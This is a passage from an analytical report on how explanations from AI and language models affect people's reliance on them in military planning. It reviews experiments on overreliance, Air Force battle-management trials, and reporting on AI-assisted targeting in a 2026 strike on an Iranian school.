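Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either alone. Neither group in the invented case does better than the system alone, which is right 80 times out of 100. This standard is demanding, but it counts every mistake equally, so a commander would have to measure the harm mistakes cause instead of accuracy.

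Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a decision before giving advice. However, officers at work often consult a model before they have formed a view. Having to commit to a road first may make them think harder, so these experiments may underestimate overreliance. A trial could test this by asking for a decision first in some cases and showing the advice immediately in others.

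Raees and Papangelis also note that most of these measures assume there is a fixed right answer, which generated text often lacks. A course of action can be good in some respects and poor in others, and experts may disagree about it. One way to address this is to take plans that experts consider sound and introduce a specific fault, such as a route over a bridge that cannot carry the trucks. Evaluators can then check whether the staff find the fault, even if there is no clear best plan.

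### Designing an operational trial

Participants should be people who do the work the explanations are meant to support. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, and the experiments averaged about 309 participants. A force will rarely find that many specialists. Dantas and colleagues had four analysts and describe the pool of qualified analysts as extremely limited. A study can get more data from each participant by having them judge one set of cases with explanations and another without, as long as the two sets are equally difficult and the conditions are swapped for half the participants.

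A small trial can detect only large effects. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 50 to 90 percent, researchers need about 20 judgments of wrong recommendations in each condition. For a rise from 50 to 60 percent, they need nearly 400. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so trials that collect several from each person need even more. A trial with ten officers that finds "no significant increase" in overreliance may easily have missed a serious one.

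The trial must include wrong outputs, and more of them than in normal use if the system is usually right. Half the answers in the study by Palod and colleagues were wrong. Schemmer and colleagues also showed people wrong advice half the time, although their system was right 86 percent of the time overall. But participants who see many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers should at least report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately, then calculate the expected harm using the system's normal error rate. The errors should also vary. If every wrong output contains an invented fact, the trial won't show whether staff notice an outdated bridge rating or a missing patrol report.

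Time limits should match the job, because an explanation that helps in ten minutes may be useless in one. Participants should be able to make the checks they could make at work, including telephone calls, and the time these take should count. Palod and colleagues chose problems their participants couldn't verify, to isolate the effect of the explanation. That is sensible for comparing kinds of explanation, but an operational trial also needs to show whether an explanation prompts people to check. Participants in that study earned the same 25 cents for each correct judgment, whichever kind of mistake they avoided. A military trial should tell participants how much worse one mistake is than the other and score them accordingly.

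An evaluation needs one group or set of cases with the same recommendations but no explanations, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the explanations helped. Cases without the model would show whether the system is worth using at all. Showing some participants a text of the same length that only rephrases the recommendation would also be useful. If they accept as many wrong recommendations as people who read the real explanation, the length or fluency of the text may be persuading both groups.

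Most experiments cover a single session, and Raees and Papangelis note that little research tracks how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system. An officer who has read 50 good explanations may skim the next one, so the trial should run for weeks if possible. Before it starts, the staff should agree on what result would make them remove the explanations. Given the drawbacks in the invented case, they should remove the explanations even if every user liked them.

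## What explanations do to people's judgment

Researchers knew before language models were in wide use that explanations can lead people to accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones, as in the invented case. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, examined whether people and AI together do better than either alone. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, it found this effect.

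Research from that period mostly concerned structured explanations, such as highlighting the parts of an image that had influenced a classifier. Language models write paragraphs instead, and readers are poor at judging whether these reflect how the model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones.

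### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The largest experiment described here is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some researchers with the earlier study of expressions of doubt. The researchers asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but not search for themselves.

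| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The differences between rows therefore matter more than the percentages.

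Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6, though the second increase could be due to chance. Sources were more useful because they raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But when people saw both sources and an explanation, as many commercial systems show them, they accepted wrong answers 8.7 points more often than with sources alone, which cancelled most of that reduction.

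Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, 65 percent of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28 percent when it also gave an explanation. A convoy officer given an explanation might not think to ask whether anyone has crossed the bridge since the engineers did.

Asking the model more questions isn't a reliable remedy, though. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. In 9 of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it. They then retried the same questions with suggested prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling the model it was wrong. Their final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. The study was too small to give reliable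 rates, but it is a reason not to treat a long conversation with a model as a check on its answers.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For the Brazil question, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half the continent's people in Brazil. People accepted wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3 percent when it didn't. Kim and colleagues suggest that systems should highlight contradictions, which seems sensible because most people accepted the wrong answers despite them. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

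### When more acceptance is worth having

The invented case exaggerated the harm. Its explanations raised acceptance of wrong recommendations twice as much as acceptance of right ones, while in the experiment with Theta the increase was more than twice as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Whether such an increase is worthwhile depends on how often the system is right and how bad each mistake is.

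As before, let p be the probability that a recommendation is right, A the cost of accepting a wrong one and R the cost of rejecting a right one. If an explanation raises acceptance of right recommendations by r and of wrong ones by s, it reduces expected harm when

A / R < p r / ((1 − p) s)

With Theta, p was 0.5, r was 11.0 points and s was 4.6, so the explanations would reduce harm only if accepting a wrong answer was less than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the limit would be about 21.5. A bridge collapse was 19 times as bad as a needless detour, so at that accuracy explanations would do slightly more good than harm for the convoy.

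That conclusion is fragile. If the true increase for wrong answers were 6 points, which the experiment can't rule out, the limit would be 16.5 and the explanations would do more harm than good. People may also respond differently to a system that is usually right. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a fairly small increase in overreliance can cancel a much larger gain when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

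### Five ways to present an exam answer

Kim and colleagues compared giving an explanation with giving none, while Palod and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation for answers that readers could not easily verify. Palod's team used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems.

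The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each also saw one type of explanation, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a rationale arguing that the answer was correct, or a dual explanation. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set.

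| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided rationale | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Accuracy here is the share of answers that people judged correctly, and false trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The paper's main text and appendix give slightly different accuracies for some groups. A short calculation shows which set to use. Because half the answers were wrong,

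wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 100 − 2 × accuracy

For the trace, this gives 75.0 + 100 − 121.0 = 54.0 percent, as in the table. The table uses the appendix figures because, unlike the main text's figures, they satisfy the equation for every group.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided rationales are "persuasive but not informative", and that only dual explanations really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and rationales significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. Their results don't support this, because false trust was highest in the group with no explanation. They attribute this to participants knowing too little to judge a bare answer, which is plausible, but it would mean that the explanations gave participants some basis for judging.

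The result for traces is especially hard to reconcile with the conclusion. People with traces accepted wrong answers as often as people with no explanation, and accepted right answers 14.6 points more often. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which reflects how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 6.2 points with no explanation, 15.0 with a summary, 16.0 with a one-sided rationale, 20.8 with a dual explanation and 21.0 with a trace.

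Dual explanations made people more cautious than traces did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read dual explanations accepted both wrong and right answers about 7 percentage points less often. If the system is wrong half the time, this caution reduces harm overall as long as accepting a wrong answer is even slightly more harmful than rejecting a right one. If the system is right 90 percent of the time and the acceptance rates stay the same, the caution helps only when accepting a wrong answer is more than about nine times as harmful. By that measure, the convoy officer should prefer the dual explanation, while a recruiter answering routine questions might do better with the trace.

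The one-sided rationale is the hardest to justify, because people accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. It is also what an officer gets by asking "why?" after a recommendation. Even so, compared with no explanation, it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8, much the same pattern as with Theta. The two experiments suggest that ordinary explanations help people accept right answers but do little or nothing to help them reject wrong ones.

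### What 25 people per group can show

These results are only weak evidence so far because the groups were so small. The percentages suggest that the no-explanation and dual-explanation groups had 24 people each rather than 25. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers. For the trace group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 44 to 63 percent.

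Palod and colleagues compared the dual explanation with every other condition, using a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between problems. Two of their 12 tests on accuracy and on acceptance of right and wrong answers gave a p-value below 0.05. Accuracy was higher with dual explanations than with none (p = 0.032), and people accepted more wrong answers with one-sided rationales than with dual explanations (p = 0.017).

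Even if no kind of explanation had any effect, 12 independent tests would give at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46 percent of the time. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and neither result is that low. The paper also gives simpler comparisons that don't use the model, and their confidence intervals for both results are consistent with no difference.

The paper's warning about traces, summaries and rationales depends on comparing them with the group that saw only answers, but no test made that comparison. People who saw traces accepted right answers 14.6 percentage points more often than that group. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent suggests this increase would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. That is also weak evidence, because it is one of many possible comparisons.

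With 100 judgments per group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 20 points or more. The largest difference in wrong answers accepted was 11 points. Detecting a difference of 7 points, such as the one between traces and dual explanations, would require about 800 judgments of wrong answers per group. If each person judged four wrong answers, each group would need at least 200 people, eight times as many as took part.

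A staff choosing between these displays can reasonably treat the dual explanation as promising and worth testing on a larger scale. Banning reasoning traces on this evidence would be unwise.

### Two studies in which explanations helped

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks much better for explanations. Thirty people judged GPT-4o's plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. The plans were right half the time. People judged 76 percent of them correctly without an explanation and 88 percent with one (p = 0.020). Their trust in the planner, rated on a seven-point scale, did not change significantly.

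But the researchers wrote these explanations themselves and stated in each one whether the plan was correct. In a typical example, they wrote that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball from room 4 to room 1. Only the people with explanations were told whether a plan was right before they judged it. The study therefore shows that people judge plans better when someone reliable has already checked them. Surprisingly, the people with explanations still got 12 percent wrong. A language model that could write such explanations reliably wouldn't have produced the faulty plans, or could have corrected them.

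The other favourable study is part of *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is mostly about whether language models can work out how much members of an online network trust one another. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions of this kind, each once with a model's reasoning and once without. With the reasoning, accuracy was 28.97 percent higher and confidence was 24.73 percent higher.

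The 28.97% increase in accuracy is presumably relative, not in percentage points, because 28.97% of the 240 answers (12 from each of 20 people) isn't a whole number. The paper reports no significance test for this experiment. People saw every question twice, and if they often saw the version with reasoning second, practice may explain some of the gain.

The volunteers had no previous knowledge of the subject, so they may have learned how to solve the problem from the reasoning. The researchers had also removed the model's final answer, so people had to read the steps and draw their own conclusion. This is more demanding than approving a recommendation, and it may work better for that reason. However, one of the three models that supplied the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions from the same network in the paper's main tests. A commander would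 most want to know what happened when the reasoning pointed to a wrong answer, but the study doesn't report this.

### Warnings and shared planning

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo and colleagues tested several interventions meant to correct people's reliance directly. According to Palod and colleagues, the interventions reduced overreliance but failed to improve appropriate reliance. A general warning would probably do the same. That can still be worthwhile if accepting a bad plan would be disastrous, but the staff will also reject more good plans.

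Another approach is to involve people in the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a language model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution or both.

Taking part helped people repair faulty plans and correct mistakes during execution. It did not make their trust match the agent's performance, and He and colleagues think plausible plans misled them. Involvement also increased mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks people made the plan worse. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues let people choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite its plan, trust seemed to rise and accuracy to fall, though neither change was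 statistically significant. An officer who has made only a small edit to a plan, such as changing the departure time, may feel that they have checked the whole plan.

### The cost of checking

The favourable and unfavourable results are easier to reconcile when we consider how much work it took to check an answer. Following a robot's plan from beginning to end is tedious, but confirming that the robot never moves ball 4 takes a few seconds. Someone who can't search the web can check almost nothing in a paragraph about Brazil's population, unless its numbers conflict. An explanation should improve judgment when checking it takes less work than redoing the task and can reveal a mistake.

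Palod and colleagues draw on a related argument from Fok and Weld's 2024 paper *In Search of Verifiability*, which concludes that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. An explanation is unnecessary for someone who can easily verify the answer, and of little use to someone who can verify neither the answer nor the explanation. Explanations should therefore be most useful to people who could solve a problem, but only slowly.

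The exam experiment allows a rough test, because participants said how familiar each problem was before they saw the model's answer.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it given more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided rationale | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
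| Dual explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

The figures show the percentage of answers that people judged correctly. Those who already knew the answer did best with no explanation, although some percentages in that column may come from as few as 13 judgments. Among people who might have solved the problem with more time, the trace, rationale and dual explanation each raised accuracy by at least about 14 percentage points, while the summary raised it by only 4. In the paper's example, the summary replaces the hardest part with the words "After performing the necessary calculations" and gives the result, so a reader has no working to check.

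The last column fits less well. People who couldn't solve a problem also judged answers better with most explanations, though they presumably couldn't check the mathematics. They may have noticed when an explanation didn't seem to make sense. Across the experiment, when people rated a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent of the answers and were right 67 percent of the time. When they rated it helpful, they accepted 87 percent and were right 56 percent of the time. An explanation that makes no sense may be a useful warning, but readers would get that warning less often from a more fluent model.

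Sources make answers easier to check, but people still have to open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people did open a source, they spent about two minutes on the question and were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with about one minute and 49 percent when they didn't. The people who opened links may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even after opening a source, people agreed with Theta 63 percent of the time when it was wrong.

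Explanations can also discourage checking by making people more confident. Suppose someone would accept a recommendation unless a check showed it to be wrong, and that the check always gives the right result. Checking is worthwhile if

c < (1 − p) A

where c is the cost of the check and p is now the person's own estimate that the recommendation is right. A good explanation lowers c. A merely persuasive one raises p, which makes the same check look like a waste of time.

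Suppose a needless detour would delay the convoy by two hours, so that a collapse is as bad as a 38-hour delay. Without a check, an officer who is 98 percent sure the bridge will hold would take the northern road, and should spend up to 46 minutes on a check. An officer who is 90 percent sure would take the southern road without a check and, by the earlier calculation, should spend up to 1 hour and 48 minutes on one. If a fluent paragraph raises the officer's confidence from 90 to 98 percent without adding evidence, a one-hour check no longer seems worth making.

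This account was fitted to the results afterward, and none of these experiments measured the effort of checking and varied it while keeping everything else the same. It still explains the pattern better than the claim that explanations are simply good or simply persuasive.

### Commanders have other ways to check

The participants in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers from an online research site, and none was a commander deciding on a real operation. Nearly all their tasks had a single right answer, unlike most decisions about a course of action.

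A commander should find checking easier than these participants did. An experienced transport officer knows what usually goes wrong on a river crossing and can telephone the patrol, while Kim and colleagues asked their participants not to search. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how easily a paragraph would persuade an officer. However, a recommendation often reaches the commander after staff have approved it, and the commander may assume that someone has opened the sources.

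For the convoy, a useful explanation would therefore include a way to check the bridge limit as well as the reason for the recommendation: "The bridge limit comes from a report that is 38 hours old. The patrol on that road can confirm it by radio in five minutes." A paragraph on why the northern road is shorter would make the recommendation more convincing without making the bridge limit any easier to check.

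## How much explanation is used under time pressure

An officer who reads that a patrol can confirm a bridge's weight limit by radio in five minutes still has to radio the patrol. What people say they want from an explanation is a poor guide to what they consult when another problem is waiting, because most would say they want sources and reasons for a recommendation that could put trucks in a river. Records of what users click, whom they call and how long they spend are better evidence, but few exist for military users.

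### How often people open a source

In the experiment with the fictional model Theta, 39 percent of the US adults who took part opened at least one link. The Pew Research Center found much less clicking in ordinary browsing. In March 2025, the 900 US adults it studied clicked a source in Google's AI summary on about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary.

One figure counts people over a whole session, and the other counts single page visits. The situations also differ, since study participants are supposed to answer a question correctly, while someone searching at home may only want to know how long a film is. Neither figure covers soldiers. The Pentagon's published figures for GenAI.mil and Maven count users and tokens, so they can't show whether a recruiter opens the regulation. A force could easily find out, because software that displays a citation can also log whether anyone opened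 it and for how long.

### What a deadline changes

Opening a source took an extra minute in the Theta experiment. An officer who handles 20 problems an hour has three minutes for each, so opening one source every time would use a third of the hour.

Experiments suggest that a deadline also changes which kind of help is worth giving. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024), people solved logic puzzles with different forms of AI assistance. Some forms were more useful under time pressure than without it, and people who tended to overrely on the AI used the assistance differently from people who didn't. Solving puzzles is very different from running a convoy, but the result is a reason to distrust any display tested only on people with plenty of time.

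Under a deadline, an officer deciding whether to make a check should also consider what it would leave undone. Suppose two recommendations are waiting, each takes five minutes to check, and there is time to check only one. The officer is 90 percent sure about the bridge, and by the earlier calculation a call about it is worth up to 1 hour and 48 minutes of delay. The officer is only 70 percent sure about the other recommendation, a fuel request, and would accept it unchecked. A mistake there would lose only an hour, so a check is worth up to 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes. The officer should check the bridge first, despite being more confident about it. A display that sorted recommendations by confidence alone would put the fuel request at the top.

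Experience with AI also affects how much people trust its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much (automation bias), and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. The task was a national security one, but the participants were members of the public. If the pattern holds for soldiers, those who have just finished a short course may be the most likely to trust AI too much.

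Senior leaders may react to pressure in the opposite way. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), Christopher Chivvis and Jennifer Kavanagh of the Carnegie Endowment examined a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan. Leaders slowed down to question the system before acting on its recommendations. This makes sense because a national leader has staff to send for answers and a mistake could start a war, while a shift officer has a queue to work through. An exercise of this kind can't show how often real leaders would behave that way, but it suggests that a faster tool need not produce a faster decision.

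### Six thousand options in an hour

The US Air Force has run the closest thing to a public trial of AI planning tools with the people who would use them. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers spend about two weeks building tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat, try them in simulated conflicts.

Later claims resemble those from the first DASH, in 2025. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools made decisions seven times as fast and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". The staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so practice may account for part of the gain.

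In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the tools had to choose the best available weapon system for a given target. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is about 300 solutions per problem from each tool. At 30 seconds per solution, an operator would need about two and a half hours to read them, but handling 20 problems in an hour leaves only about three minutes for each.

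Six options are enough to fill three minutes, so an operator can only read from the top of the list. The tools ranked their options using the commander's intent and the changing situation, so a line on why the first option beats the second could be worth reading. A paragraph on each of 300 options is useless.

The quality of the top options also matters, but the public accounts don't report it. According to the same release, about 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. If the ranking didn't favour valid options and the errors were independent, the top three would include at least one invalid option in about 66 percent of problems (1 − 0.7³). A good ranking would make this much less frequent.

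Officials' accounts of the speed differ. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Col. John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, spoke of recommendations "sixteen-fold faster" and a thirtyfold increase in their number. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, recalled that the machine took about 8 seconds to produce 10 options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce 3. By his figures, the machine was about 120 times as fast but produced only about three times as many options. The two men may have had different teams or tasks in mind, but neither set of figures should be quoted as the result of DASH 2.

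The general also acknowledged that some options were not viable, such as a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. A battle manager told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. These problems are consistent with the official claim that the software's error rate matched the human one, since people under pressure also make many mistakes. But a crew can't discuss each of 300 options as it could if it had produced only three.

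The cloud example suggests that software could explain a long list better by grouping options by what they assume. One line such as "these 120 options need clear sky" would let an operator who knows about the cloud reject all of them at once.

### What the 97 percent means

The task in DASH 3, held in the autumn of 2025, was to produce whole courses of action, such as a plan for moving aircraft away from a damaged base. According to the Air Force's account on DVIDS, the military's media service, 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard. Ohlund said his team "didn't observe hallucinations".

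This compares the best of several tools with the people as a group. Ohlund himself gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had put participants under stress and deliberately given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

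Weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, had a limited role. The simulation couldn't fully represent it, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. It is therefore unclear whether the best tool was ever tested with an infrared weapon and a cloudy sky.

People's own plans failed about half the time on these problems, so the same people would probably struggle to find the 3 percent of the software's plans that were unsound. They would need explanations that cite facts they can look up, such as a missile's range, because they couldn't rely on a feeling that a plan is wrong.

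Their trust still grew. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen told the Air Force that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the system after seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. Treating an output as a draft is sensible. But someone whose trust in a tool grows over two weeks, with its developers at hand, might also be moving from Horowitz and Kahn's first group to their second.

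In May 2026 the Air Force connected three kinds of tool in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that the first tool recommends what could be done about a target, the second ranks the capabilities for doing it, and the third adds the supporting forces and timing. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. That is about ten minutes each, though the team had less practice a week earlier. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that the data analysis was still under way.

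Connecting tools in sequence makes explanation harder. If each of three tools is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The explanation from the last tool might justify its choice of tanker aircraft very well even though the mistake is in the first tool's reading of the target.

### What the experiments leave unrecorded

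None of these accounts identifies which tools, if any, were language models. Breaking Defense describes the software in DASH 1 as "agentic AI", while officials mostly speak of microservices and algorithms. In DASH 3, Ohlund singled out language models as a hallucination risk, which suggests that some teams used them or might use them. A conventional search program seems more likely to have produced six thousand ranked solutions in an hour, but this is a guess. The experiments are good evidence of how many options a staff could face, but weak evidence about explanations in words.

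Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and that this made battle managers more confident. That confidence is welcome only if the reasons helped them choose correctly, which his remark doesn't establish. An Air Force research unit collected data on performance, workload and teamwork, but the public reports contain no figures on how often operators read the reasons, or whether reading them exposed a bad option. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's official account of a later sprint, cites a researcher who says that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources", but it gives no figures. The organisers could get such figures by planting faulty options, as in the trial design described earlier.

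### Human review in the Iran campaign

The 2026 campaign against Iran is the hardest real test so far of how much people check under pressure, but there is little public information about that checking. Officials have repeatedly said that people made the decisions. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." This may well be true, but it covers only who approved a strike, not what that person saw, how long they had, or whether anyone had opened the underlying intelligence.

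Congress doesn't seem to know either. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said Congress didn't have enough detail to tell whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth at what point people review AI output and whether anyone had verified the school in Minab as a target.

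That strike, on the first day, is the best documented case. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described a series of smaller failures. The site was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown walls separating it from the base since about 2017. An analyst had reportedly noted changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the note played the same role as the patrol report in the convoy case.

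The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody or something had checked. A display can prevent this misunderstanding by stating what it hasn't done, for example "nobody has confirmed the use of this site since 2016". (The date is invented.)

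In another version of events, commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, according to recent reporting mentioned by Just Security, a law and policy journal. Both versions could be true if the warnings came from people and the staff were waiting for one from the software. Better software could supply a missing warning, but if commanders ignored warnings, the remedy is a rule that somebody must answer them before the strike goes ahead.

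There was little time for either. The investigation's officials said that much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in past conflicts, took several minutes with Maven. Spending fifteen minutes checking each of the first day's 1,000 or more targets would have taken at least 250 hours. A staff of dozens could do that in a few days, but no public source reports how much checking took place. The specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Hegseth had cut their units by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

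In September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and no serving official. Their warning is informed opinion about supervision in general and adds no evidence about what reviewers in Iran did.

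These statements differ a good deal in standing:

| Statement | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| People make the lethal decisions | Hegseth | Official statement, with no public record of what reviewers saw |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials in the Pentagon's investigation | Press report of an unreleased investigation |
| The software was not at fault | Palantir | Position of the company concerned |
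| The US did not do everything feasible to verify the target | United Nations investigators | Finding of a fact-finding mission, not a court |
| Approval alone may not ensure control | Witnesses at the September hearing | Expert opinion about military AI in general |

As of late September, no public finding had attributed the school strike to an error by an AI system. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The same person said the functions had caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for false alarms or missed mistakes.

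### Who checks what

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years. The idea is sound, but the bill should require the second source to be independent of the first, rather than just non-AI. The database that listed the school as a military site was a non-AI source, so a commander could have satisfied such a rule by consulting it. Independent sources include a recent photograph or a call to someone nearby, but not another model with the same reports.

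A commander will rarely do this checking personally. Ohlund compares a battle manager to a staff officer who has to "package the options for the general", so someone below the commander has to open the sources. A target goes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If three reviewers working independently each have an even chance of noticing an outdated source, all three will miss it one time in eight. If the second and third read only the first reviewer's summary, all three will miss it half the time.

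A staff can avoid relying on one unchecked summary by assigning each check to a named person. Before any question comes up, an analyst can keep a list of the bridges in the area, with the latest observation of each. The officer who queries the model opens the one source the recommendation depends on and looks for anything newer. The commander reads two lines, which should include what the staff could not confirm.

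Suppose the convoy officer has four minutes before the commander wants a recommendation. The call to the patrol takes five, so it has to start first:

1. In the first 20 seconds, find the fact that would reverse the advice. Here it is a bridge limit below 30 tonnes.
2. By 40 seconds, have a colleague radio the patrol and ask for the limit.
3. Until about two minutes, open the engineers' report and check the limit, the date, and whether it applies to one truck at a time or a whole column.
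4. Until three minutes, search the patrol log for the bridge by name and grid reference. Asking the model "are you sure?" would use up the same minute without adding a new report.
5. In the last minute, write to the commander.

If the log has nothing yet, the message could be:

> The north route is 30 km shorter, but we can use it only if the bridge still bears 30 tonnes. That rating is 38 hours old.
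> We are asking the patrol now and expect an answer in two minutes. The trucks should hold at the fork until then.

The officer has skipped the model's reasoning trace, the route survey and the doctrine on convoy spacing. The commander can let the trucks start on time because they don't have to commit to a road until they reach the fork. When the patrol answers "25 tonnes", the trucks take the southern road.

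## Tested performance and the duty to give reasons

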